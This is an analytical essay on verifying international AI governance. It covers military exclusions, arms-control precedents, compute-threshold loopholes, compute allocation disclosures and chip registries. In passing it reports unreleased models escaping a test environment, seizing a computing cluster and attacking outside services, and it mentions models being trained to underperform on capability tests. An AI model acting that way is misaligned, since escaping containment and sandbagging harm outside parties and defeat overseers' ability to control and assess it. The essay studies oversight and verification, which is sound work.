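The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whatever type of entity does the work, so it covers a private contractor as well as an army. *Recital 24*, an explanatory note to the Act available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies the exclusion partly by the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. A further passage, reproduced by the data-protection consultancy DATUREX, extends the exclusion to civilian systems used for military purposes.

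Because of the word "exclusively", a developer that sells one system to both businesses and armed forces must still follow the Act for the civilian sales. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* adds that other laws may narrow the exception, and that officials will struggle to separate national security from public security, such as ordinary policing. These limits matter most for systems with mixed uses. They would hardly affect a defence ministry that trained a model for itself, because the Act's duties on large models begin when a provider puts one on the market.

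The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, was the first binding international treaty on the subject. It covers public authorities as well as companies, but a member "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that it respects international law and its own democratic institutions. Matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope of this Convention," and that exclusion has no such conditions. The convention also leaves out most research on systems that aren't yet available for use, which would include much frontier training.

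US rules cover government training no better. SB 53 lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect national security, and the White House Accord commits companies but not the government that signed it. No law or pledge now in force clearly requires a government to tell outsiders about its own training runs.

### What arms-control treaties have covered

Governments have sometimes let foreigners inspect their most sensitive sites. Their treaties took years to negotiate, and each left something important out.

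#### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept checks on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, whether a company or a ministry owns it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has such agreements with more than 180 states. In recent years it has safeguarded about 1,300 facilities and other locations and made around 3,000 inspections and similar visits a year.

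The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. They don't have to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but each has volunteered a list of facilities from which the agency can choose. The American offer excludes sites with "direct national security significance". The IAEA has recently inspected only around a dozen facilities across all five countries. An AI regime on this model would make inspections voluntary for the United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, and mandatory only for other countries.

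Even full nuclear safeguards allow a state to withdraw material for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine fuel. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiated which of its reactors to safeguard. After a 2005 agreement with the United States, it put 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some still under construction, under safeguards and kept the other eight outside.

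A similar split between civilian and military data centres would be harder to maintain, because an operator can switch a cluster to different work in minutes. Inspectors can also weigh uranium and treat a missing amount as evidence, but chips stay in place after a forbidden training run, so even a perfect count doesn't show what they were used for.

#### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers both public and private plants, based on which chemicals they handle and in what quantity. For example, a plant that makes or uses more than 10 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks and of mustard gas, is open to routine inspection. For phosgene, which the plastics industry makes in much larger amounts, the threshold is 200 tonnes.

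The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can inspect roughly 5,000 industrial sites. Before the pandemic, it carried out 241 industry inspections a year, so an average site could expect one about every 20 years, though inspectors visited the riskier ones more often. Governments also had to declare their own chemical weapons and destroy them under the organisation's supervision. By July 2023 they had destroyed all the declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes.

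Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, including a military base. Under the convention, the host can't refuse, but it can use "managed access", which means covering equipment, switching off computers or limiting which rooms inspectors enter. In more than 25 years, no member has demanded one of these inspections. The US law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

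The timetable for chemical inspections would be far too slow for AI. A host country may take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. At its projected capacity, Colossus 2 could complete two 10^26 FLOP training runs in that time. Chemical inspectors can also test samples for residues, but a computation leaves no comparable evidence unless someone has kept tamper-resistant records.

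#### US-Russian treaties

Until 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union verified their nuclear arms agreements with their own satellites and other intelligence. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of that year added on-site inspections. Each side listed its missile sites, and in the summer of 1988 inspectors visited more than 100 in the Soviet bloc and about 30 on the American side. Each country could then make 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty.

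New START, which took effect in 2011, covered long-range nuclear weapons. It opened about 35 facilities in Russia and 17 in the United States to inspection, and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The two countries completed 328 inspections before the pandemic halted the visits in 2020. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. But the treaty didn't limit warheads in storage or short-range nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and New START expired in February 2026.

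These treaties are the best evidence that rivals can inspect each other's military sites, but they had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. They involved two governments with similar arsenals, and large missiles have no civilian use. AI chips have both civilian and military uses and are often in private buildings, and thieves can copy the finished model.

| Precedent | Sites open to inspection | Inspections | Coverage of military sites | Main difficulty for AI |
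|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | About 1,300 facilities and other locations | About 3,000 visits a year | Peaceful activities only, with voluntary offers from nuclear powers | The leading states would face the fewest checks |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Roughly 5,000 industrial sites, plus weapons sites | 241 a year in industry before the pandemic | Full on paper, but no challenge inspection so far | Access takes days and computing leaves no residue |
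| INF Treaty | More than 130 at the start | Up to 185 at short notice per side | Listed missile sites | Missiles are easier to tell from civilian equipment |
| New START | About 52 | 328 in total | Listed bases and other facilities | Two states, with no private owners |

The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of leaving out inspections. It has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no system for verifying compliance. Harack and colleagues attribute this partly to the great powers' belief that secret violations wouldn't seriously threaten them, and partly to fears that inspections would expose the biotechnology industry's trade secrets. The Soviet Union signed the convention, then ran a vast biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. A government could similarly disguise military AI training as commercial work.

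### How well the nuclear comparison fits

Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She does find the comparison useful as a warning about concentrated power, because the US president alone can order a nuclear launch and the heads of AI companies also make momentous decisions alone. But governments don't give nuclear weapons to the public, and a launched missile does its damage directly. A released model causes harm later, when people misuse it on a large scale.

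That objection affects what a regime must cover. A regime copied from nuclear treaties would focus on production sites and stockpiles, but it could do little once a developer had released the model. A state project would fit the nuclear comparison better in one respect, because a political leader might control access to the model and never release it. But thieves could still steal the weights, and inspectors would not detect the theft by counting chips.

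Defenders of the comparison reply that chips, like nuclear material, are scarce and hard to hide in large quantities. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that the supply of chips is even more concentrated than the supply of nuclear goods. Each sensitive good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Belfield accepts that his case would weaken if developers could spread training across many sites or if better algorithms greatly reduced the need for chips.

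The reply is convincing for large training runs, but much less so for finished models. It supports borrowing the IAEA's methods to decide which sites to inspect, but not expecting those inspections to keep a model contained once it exists.

Belfield proposes four institutions, which could grow out of existing ones over years or decades:

- National regulators would start with notice of large training runs and might later require approval in advance. They would also audit data centres. In one method, an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to a random chip, and a late answer suggests that the chip is busy with undeclared work.
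- An International AI Agency would align the national systems and monitor them. It would begin with joint model tests by government AI safety institutes and later try out data-centre inspections.
- A Secure Chips Agreement would stop advanced chips from going to any state without a certified system. It would rely on a chip registry, a record of each change of owner and random audits.
- A partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training at highly secure sites. It would start with a pilot project and eventually absorb the remaining ones.

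The plan puts the most pressure on countries that import chips. It would have less effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips, and on China as it makes more of its own. A further problem is that the government leading the partnership would also have great influence over who could buy chips. Belfield puts agreements with adversaries last, after the partnership has brought in other projects, but adversaries would probably want inspection rights much earlier.

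### What outsiders could verify

In their 2025 study for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues assumed difficult conditions: developers could train large models across scattered sites, algorithms would improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and treaties might have to cover even that work. They then asked which agreements governments could verify immediately and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

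Agreements to pool resources did best. Members of a joint project can usually see enough of its work to know that nobody is misusing their contributions. States outside the project can't see that work, so a partnership like Belfield's might reassure its members but alarm other states.

Compliance with rules about what data centres compute could not be verified in 2025, but the study found that it probably could be within five years. A crash programme for a few key data centres might take about a year, and a stronger system covering more chips might take one to three years. Intelligence agencies could help find false declarations, but they couldn't replace such a system.

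The study was much more pessimistic about AI in weapons. Almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it, so governments are unlikely to let foreigners look closely. Governments could also change the software after an inspection. International authority to shut down AI systems in an emergency would face severe political obstacles too, because a rival might use it to gain an advantage in war.

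The hardest political barrier is the use of models in weapons, not state ownership of a training site. A defence ministry could in principle prove that a run in its data centre stayed below a size limit without showing anyone how it uses the model in a drone. It is much less certain that the ministry would agree to do so. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that, on a pessimistic reading of history, states have never significantly restrained a strategically important military technology that had no substitute.

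### Ways to cover state sites without exposing their secrets

The INF Treaty is a useful model for checking a secret site from its edge. For 13 years, up to 30 American inspectors could live outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They watched the gates and could check any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, so they didn't need to tour the production lines. At Votkinsk, an X-ray machine helped them distinguish a banned missile from a similar-looking permitted one.

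A data centre needs checks on the data passing through its cables as well as on what passes through its physical gate. Inspectors would first confirm which chips and connections were inside. Harack and colleagues think this visit should reveal little of military value, because a person walking through sees mainly the building's layout and hardware. They advise governments to keep AI clusters away from weapons and other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors have no reason to go near that equipment.

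Their design for checking the computations themselves has several steps:

1. The government runs the job in its own data centre. Equipment that both sides have inspected records digital fingerprints of the job's data, like those described earlier for network traffic, without revealing the data itself.
2. The government later takes the encrypted records to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected and continue to monitor.
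3. Software there confirms that the records match the fingerprints, then tests whether the job followed the rules.
4. Both sides receive the result, and the neutral centre deletes the records.

An inspecting country could use the tests to spy. It might, for example, test whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and so learn about a weakness in the other side's forces. The government under inspection would therefore want to examine the test software and refuse suspicious tests, but if it saw every detail, it could prepare a model to pass. Harack and colleagues suggest bringing in neutral third parties and using public software to check the private tests, but they don't claim to have solved the problem. They also say it isn't yet clear that anyone can build a neutral data centre secure enough for this work.

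A government could protect some secrets by handing over the fingerprints immediately but revealing the records months later, when they would be less useful to an enemy. The delay could shrink as trust grew. It would suit a treaty meant to deter cheating, but not one meant to stop a dangerous run before it finished.

Militaries may also want to hide where their chips are. Harack and colleagues propose putting small data centres in shipping containers. Inspectors would check and seal each container before the government moved it to a secret location, and sensors would report any tampering. The idea is speculative, and an enemy might locate the containers by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and seeing when their sensors registered it. Repairs would also be awkward, because a container might have to return for inspection each time someone opened it.

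Containers would be better suited to running military models than to training frontier ones. If each held 500 H100s, a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days would take 58 containers joined by fast connections. Governments could therefore agree to train only at large, known sites and to keep the containers for inference. A rival could then monitor the training without learning where the armed forces ran their models.

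Some governments will ask to exempt a few sites altogether. Harack and colleagues would allow a limited number of exemptions at first and tighten the limit over time. The exempt sites could hold only a very small share of the country's computing power. If a country had 10 million H100e and a perfect system covered 80% of them, the other 2 million could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in about two weeks at the working speed assumed earlier. To prevent even a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days, the country would have to exempt fewer than 29,000 H100e, or about 0.3% of its total.

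A better starting point would be to put the same duties on every large site, whoever owns it. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this for industrial plants, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for their country's space activities, whether a public agency or a private company carries them out. For AI, every site above a set size would have to declare its chips, accept monitoring at its edge and account for large computing jobs. A government could ask to cover equipment or delay disclosure at a military site, but it would still have to declare the site.

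If the same rules covered government and company sites, a government couldn't escape them by buying a data centre or classifying a contract, and inspectors wouldn't need to decide whether a company was truly private. If military and commercial sites filed the same basic declaration, nobody could tell from the form which sites mattered most to the armed forces. Equal treatment would be difficult to negotiate, because defence ministries would have to accept foreign checks before anyone suspected them of cheating. It would probably be easier to agree on while companies still run most large sites than after governments have moved secret work into them.

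## Which of a developer's computing activities must be covered?

Even if inspectors can enter every large data centre, the rules must still define which computing jobs they cover. Most current thresholds count the arithmetic used to train one model. That was a reasonable shortcut when the EU drafted its AI Act, because pretraining then made up 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to an article that Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind policy staff. Developers now improve models in several other ways, some of which add nothing to the count.

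### What a FLOP count includes and misses

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) on an enormous body of text. A FLOP count is a good measure of this stage. For a standard model, the total is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. A developer planning to train a model with 500 billion weights on 33 trillion tokens therefore knows in advance that it will need about 10^26 FLOP.

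In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring answers. Laws that add up compute across all stages of training count this stage, but a FLOP used here can improve a model far more than one used in pretraining. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on top of it. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. On a graduate-level science test, o1, which also takes longer to answer each question, scored 77%, against 48% for GPT-4o. At that ratio of extra training to pretraining, a developer could give a 9 × 10^25 FLOP model the same extra training and stay below California's threshold.

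Compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months when Epoch AI published those figures in 2025, so it may no longer be a small addition. The count also usually leaves out the reward model, a separate model that scores the answers.

Experiments are the largest gap in a count that covers only the final model's training. Researchers test ideas about data, design and training methods in many smaller runs. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, most of it on experiments and unreleased models rather than the final runs of the models it released.

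Developers also use models to generate much of the data used to train newer ones. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating this data took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget. The EU counts this compute towards a model's training total, but President Biden's executive order did not. The EU's rule is hard to apply when developers also use models to grade and filter data, or to build practice environments for other models, as they did for the Chinese model Kimi K2.

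Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher", and most rules count only the student's training run. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Frontier models may need a larger share, but at that ratio the student of a 2 × 10^26 FLOP teacher would need only 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold. California's rules would still cover a developer that had trained the teacher itself, but they might not cover a second company that collected the teacher's answers through a paid account and trained on those.

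Finally, developers use their own models to do AI research. A model's weights don't change while it writes code and chooses experiments, so this work adds nothing to any training total. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with similar time. It is less clear whether such help has sped up the field as a whole. IFP notes that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no acceleration as of August 2026.

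Better accounting could close some of these gaps. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) look for ways to stop developers from escaping a threshold by reusing or expanding existing models. A law could add the teacher model's compute to the student's, for example, but then a small firm that distilled a large open model would have to count the compute a frontier developer used to train it. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) want rules that are hard to game but don't discourage safety work. If safety tests counted towards the total, a developer just below the threshold would have a reason to skip some.

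A developer could also split one large job into pieces to avoid a rule. Seferis and Fist think cloud providers could probably detect this (*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*). Their method wouldn't help with ordinary experiments, which are small for legitimate reasons.

### Compute allocation disclosures

The alternative is to cover everything a developer does with its chips. Interest in this grew after July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "pacing" automated AI research. Pacing means deliberately delaying more capable models. As a first step, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that developers regularly report how they divide their compute among uses and that outside auditors check the reports.

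Lifland argues that almost any rule short of switching chips off requires monitoring every chip a developer uses, because the developer could otherwise break the rule on unmonitored ones. He also thinks a regime should slow experiments as well as large training runs. If it delayed only the runs, better algorithms would accumulate unused. They could cause a sudden jump in capabilities when the next run went ahead, or a rival could steal them first.

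In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, describe how the disclosures would work. Each company would keep a database covering all the chip-hours it uses. For a research job, the database would record who owns the job, which chips it used and when, the code and data, and any AI agent that started it. For a model answering requests, the database would record the model, the number of tokens, and whether the results feed into training. The company would also keep the conversation, unless it has promised the customer not to.

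The company would then convert its chip-hours into a common unit such as H100e. Suppose it uses 500,000 H100s to serve customers and 250,000 newer chips, each twice as fast, for research. Research takes a third of the chip-hours but half of the computing power. A company that could choose its own conversion rates could make its research look smaller, so Dean and Larsen want the rates published too.

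AI tools and staff would next sort the jobs by purpose. "Capabilities" work includes anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. The company would publish each category's share of computing, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category. An independent auditor would verify the report. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California requires, then move them to financial filings or another channel with serious penalties for false statements.

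Anthropic has already published a snapshot of its compute allocation. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company also says it plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

### Working through the example

Dean and Larsen give two illustrative disclosures, one for a company developing AI at full speed and one for a company that has moved compute away from capabilities work. The last column shows the legal minimums that the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed earlier.

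| Use of compute | Full speed | Paced | Earlier proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | At least 70% |
| Serving customers, with results used in training | 2% | 1% | Not allowed |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% | No separate figure |
| Capabilities research and training | 64% | 19% | About 5% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% | At least 25%, with results published |
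| Idle | 7% | 7% | No separate figure |

In the full-speed example, the true capabilities share is 66%, because the 2% of compute that both serves customers and supplies training data counts as capabilities work, along with the other 64%. A company that reported all customer traffic as harmless would hide that 2%. In the paced example, the share falls to 20%, which cuts the compute for capabilities work by about 70%.

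Suppose the full-speed company has 1 million H100e, about as much as Meta's lab used at the end of 2025. At the working speed assumed earlier for an H100, the 64% would perform about 8 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. A final run as large as Grok 4's would use 6% of that, so a law that counted only the final run would leave out the other 94%.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent disaster, and would use the time to negotiate something stronger. The estimate assumes that AI is close to improving itself quickly, which is disputed.

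The descriptions of randomly chosen projects would be a fairly good check on capabilities work mislabelled as other research. In the paced example, other research takes 11% of the company's compute, or 110,000 H100e. If a tenth of that were capabilities work, a sample of 30 projects, weighted by compute, would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If a fiftieth were, the chance would be 45% for one report and 70% over two. An auditor would still have to recognise the project from the company's own description.

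The disclosures are much weaker evidence that no forbidden run took place. Dean and Larsen say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, our company could hide 60,000 H100e. In 100 days, those chips could complete a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the Texas example. A regime could use the disclosures to check broad shares of compute, but would need to monitor individual jobs more closely to enforce a ban on large runs.

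### Safety research or capability research?

Much AI research serves both safety and capabilities. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it also helped make chatbots commercially useful. A better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning could help developers both supervise the model and train a stronger one. Developers understand their own projects much better than a regulator does, and if safety work is exempt from a cap, developers have a good reason to describe their projects as safety work.

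Dean and Larsen use a broad definition that counts all mixed projects as capabilities work. This makes cheating harder, but a strict cap would then crowd out useful safety research. They admit that their definition is not precise and that there are many edge cases.

The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal avoids most of the sorting by requiring companies to publish the code and results of their exempt safety work. A company that used the exemption for capability research would pay for all of it and share the benefits with its competitors. This seems more practical than asking an auditor to judge researchers' intentions. But companies would keep their best models and production code out of the published work, so some of that work would be less relevant to the systems that matter. The proposal would allow auditors to approve redactions and begin with a safety minimum of only 5%, so that little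 would be lost if companies misused all of it.

Publication also spreads any capability gains to every other developer, including foreign ones. Confidential review by auditors might sometimes be safer for an international regime whose members are trying to slow frontier AI development together.

### Running approved models or allowing some training

A stricter regime could avoid the sorting problem by temporarily banning all training. Developers could then use their chips only to run approved models for customers. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) contrasts this with a regime that checks whether training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP.

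| | Only approved models may run | Limited training allowed |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors must observe | Which model produced each output, and whether the chips did anything else | The size and purpose of each training job, and which earlier weights it started from |
| Information at risk | Customers' requests and the approved weights | The same, plus training code, data and new algorithms |
| Cost to developers | No new models and no fixes that need training | Slower progress, more detailed audits |
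| Main way to cheat | Use permitted outputs as future training data | Split a large run, or label it as permitted work |

Inspectors could check that only approved models are running by repeating a random sample of requests on trusted hardware and comparing the outputs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic alternative, in which a company commits to one model and then proves that each response came from it. Such a proof covers only the responses that the company submits, so inspectors would still need to account for the rest of the chips' time.

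Other measures would make training impractical instead of trying to detect it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, which would erase a partly trained model before anyone could save it. Another option is to recompute outputs so thoroughly that less than 0.01% of the data leaving a site could carry hidden information. The article's guess is that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that worked around such measures, unless AI sped up the research. Wiping memory may be difficult, though. In an early test, the engineering firm Amodo Design reportedly took about 24 hours to wipe a single rack of equipment and still missed a lot of its memory.

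A regime that allowed only inference would also let some research continue. Approved models could generate training data, attempt problems for later reinforcement learning, or help staff design better algorithms. Companies could store the results until the training ban ended, so the regime would need rules about what they may keep.

Lui cautions against putting all or most of the technical and political effort into the inference-only approach, though she accepts that it has some use and that checking limited training is arguably more demanding. Her warning seems right, because governments may never agree to stop all training, and tools that can only confirm that no training is happening wouldn't help enforce a cap. A ban would also presumably end at some point, and inspectors would then need a way to check the training that followed.

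Neither approach is ready for use between rivals. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training, if signed today, would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. *Beyond Training* rates 20 ways to monitor or control deployed models. Fifteen build on technology already in commercial use, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

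Domestic regulators could start with the disclosures because they can punish false statements. For a treaty, it would make sense to develop inference checks first, if they are easier, while also funding work on training checks.

### Compute triggers and capability triggers

A regime must also decide what triggers a developer's duties. A compute threshold is practical because developers can estimate compute before training starts, auditors can check it afterwards, and it is roughly comparable across companies. But the compute needed to reach a given capability changes as algorithms improve, whereas a capability threshold would track what the model can do.

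On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity indicates how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training.

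A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had to pick between two equally likely ones. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The loss of OpenAI's models was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when they began solving open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A small change in perplexity can therefore accompany a very large change in ability.

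Perplexity has one clear advantage over FLOP in that it reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms as well as the amount of compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of several measures and quotes a commenter who prefers it to raw compute for this reason.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss alone would be a poor limit because it doesn't capture what a model learns in reinforcement learning and labs could game it. A loss limit would also give labs a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score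 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much this would weaken a perplexity cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% range of 35–75%. If the result also holds for the leading companies, the cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, especially since companies under a cap would put more effort into other methods.

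Comparing companies is also a problem, because each lab measures loss on its own private code. A regulator would need a common test that no developer had seen. The Altman and Brockman essay names no outside verifier, while Kaplan's reply proposes evaluators inside the labs. The essay also says OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September. Verified compute disclosures could have let others confirm the pause.

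Direct tests of skills, such as hacking or AI research, would be closer to what governments care about. But companies might train a model to underperform on them. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and reviewing how the company had trained it. The tests also come late, because a company has to at least partly train a model before anyone can test it. The largest sites can train models so fast that a test every few months might miss several new ones.

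It would be better to use the two kinds of trigger for different purposes. A developer's total compute could bring it into the regime and require it to report its work, including its experiments. The regulator could then use capability tests, repeated during training, to decide which models need stronger safeguards or a delay. A developer with unusually efficient algorithms might stay below the compute threshold, so the regulator should also be able to bring in a company based on test results.

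### Models that stay inside the company

A rule that applies only once a model is released would miss some of the most important uses of AI. In July 2026, according to IFP, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to escape a test environment, take over one of the company's computing clusters and attack outside services, including Hugging Face. Even without a release, they affected people outside the company. IFP also warns that a growing gap between internal and public models could give one company a great deal of economic or political power.

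In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart from the evaluation group METR to estimate this gap for Anthropic. Between late February and late September 2026, the best internal model was about 5 points ahead of the best public one on Anthropic's capability index. If Kaplan used the same index, 5 points is about a third of the distance between GPT-4o and o1.

Brinton would let labs use only publicly released models for their own AI research. This rule would be easy to understand, but it could encourage a company to release a dangerous model early so that its researchers could use it. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies instead wait a fixed period, perhaps nine months after a model finishes training, before using it for AI research, whether or not they have released it.

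annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a shorter wait that would begin during training. Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. Before using one internally for anything except safety tests, a developer would send an auditor its hash, a short digital fingerprint of the exact weights, and wait. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. It would apply only to model families substantially more capable than the last one to complete the wait, and the auditor could allow early use in an emergency.

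An auditor enforcing any of these delays would need to know which model each internal job was running. Lifland points out that the auditor must also check for indirect use, such as a company selling a restricted model to an outside firm and then bringing back the firm's research results. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would record the model, the user and any research jobs the model launched, so they could help enforce a delay as well as a cap.

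Companies would still need to test models and study their failures during the wait. A regime could allow that work on a separate, monitored cluster whose results couldn't be used in training. Coverage would then begin when a developer first saved a working checkpoint, which may be months before the public hears of the model.

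## Which data centres, chips and factories must be counted?

Rules about training runs, waiting periods and capability tests all depend on the verifier knowing which chips could have done the training. It can learn this by tracking chips from the factory or by finding the buildings that house them. Either way, it needs a size below which it stops counting.

### From the factory to the shredder

The most detailed plan for counting chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which inspectors would track each new AI chip from fabrication to a declared data centre and keep it on a register until its destruction is certified.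 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares such a register to inspectors' accounts of nuclear material and rates it feasible in the near term.

| Stage | Who is there | What a regime could record |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei and some start-ups | Chip types in scope; orders by customer |
| Logic fabrication | Mostly TSMC, with two or three plants for the main process in 2025 | Wafers produced |
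| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Memory stacks shipped, and to whom |
| Packaging | Mostly TSMC | Each finished chip, with a serial number |
| Server assembly | Dell, HPE, Supermicro, Lenovo and others | Which chips are in which server |
| Shipment | Exporters, carriers and customs offices | Destination and proof of arrival |
| Storage | Distributors and future operators | Sealed stock |
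| Use | Cloud companies, developers, universities and many smaller owners | Location, operator and connections |
| Resale and repair | Many dealers and workshops | Changes of owner |
| Destruction | Approved recyclers | A certificate for each serial number |

The early stages have the fewest firms, but they aren't equally useful to inspect. The factories that make the logic circuits for AI chips also make processors for phones and laptops. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used about 12% of the advanced logic supply in 2025. They used more than 90%, by value, of the high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and logic in one unit. Inspectors in a packaging plant would therefore spend nearly all their time on AI chips, while those in a logic factory would have to sort AI chips from phone and laptop processors.

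Packaging also looks like the best place to start a chip's record, because that is where the chip first exists as a single countable object. The packaging plants' reports could be checked against the memory makers' sales. If each chip needs eight stacks of memory and the three makers ship 8 million stacks in a quarter, the plants should report about 1 million chips, after allowing for breakages, spare stock and memory sold for other uses. A gap of 50,000 chips would be worth investigating, since that many H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 58 days.

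Once servers ship, the number of parties grows quickly. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look for checks on exported chips that the US government could introduce within about a year. Some would establish where the chips are, and others who buys or rents them and what they are being used for. Commerce Department officials, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out these checks. A register mainly needs to record location. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research describes one way to check this remotely, in which a chip answers signals from several servers and the delays show roughly where it is. But a skilled attacker could extract the chip's secret key and have a machine somewhere else answer.

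MIRI's draft treaty requires a government to give 14 days' notice of any planned chip transfer, even within its own borders, and wait for approval. Repairs could make that rule hard to follow. If 5% of the chips at a 100,000-chip site fail each year, technicians replace about 14 a day. The treaty's technical body would probably have to approve a stock of spares in advance instead of judging every swap.

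Resale and scrap also need rules, because someone could build a cluster from chips that their owners had written off. The draft counts broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and it bans selling salvaged parts without permission. It also requires governments to find the chips sold before the register began. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of a growing total.

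### Counting buildings or counting chips

A regime could instead register every data centre above a certain size. Buildings don't move, and grid companies already know which customers draw the most power. Outsiders can also recognise large sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Floor space is a weaker guide to a site's capacity, because newer equipment packs much more computing into the same area.

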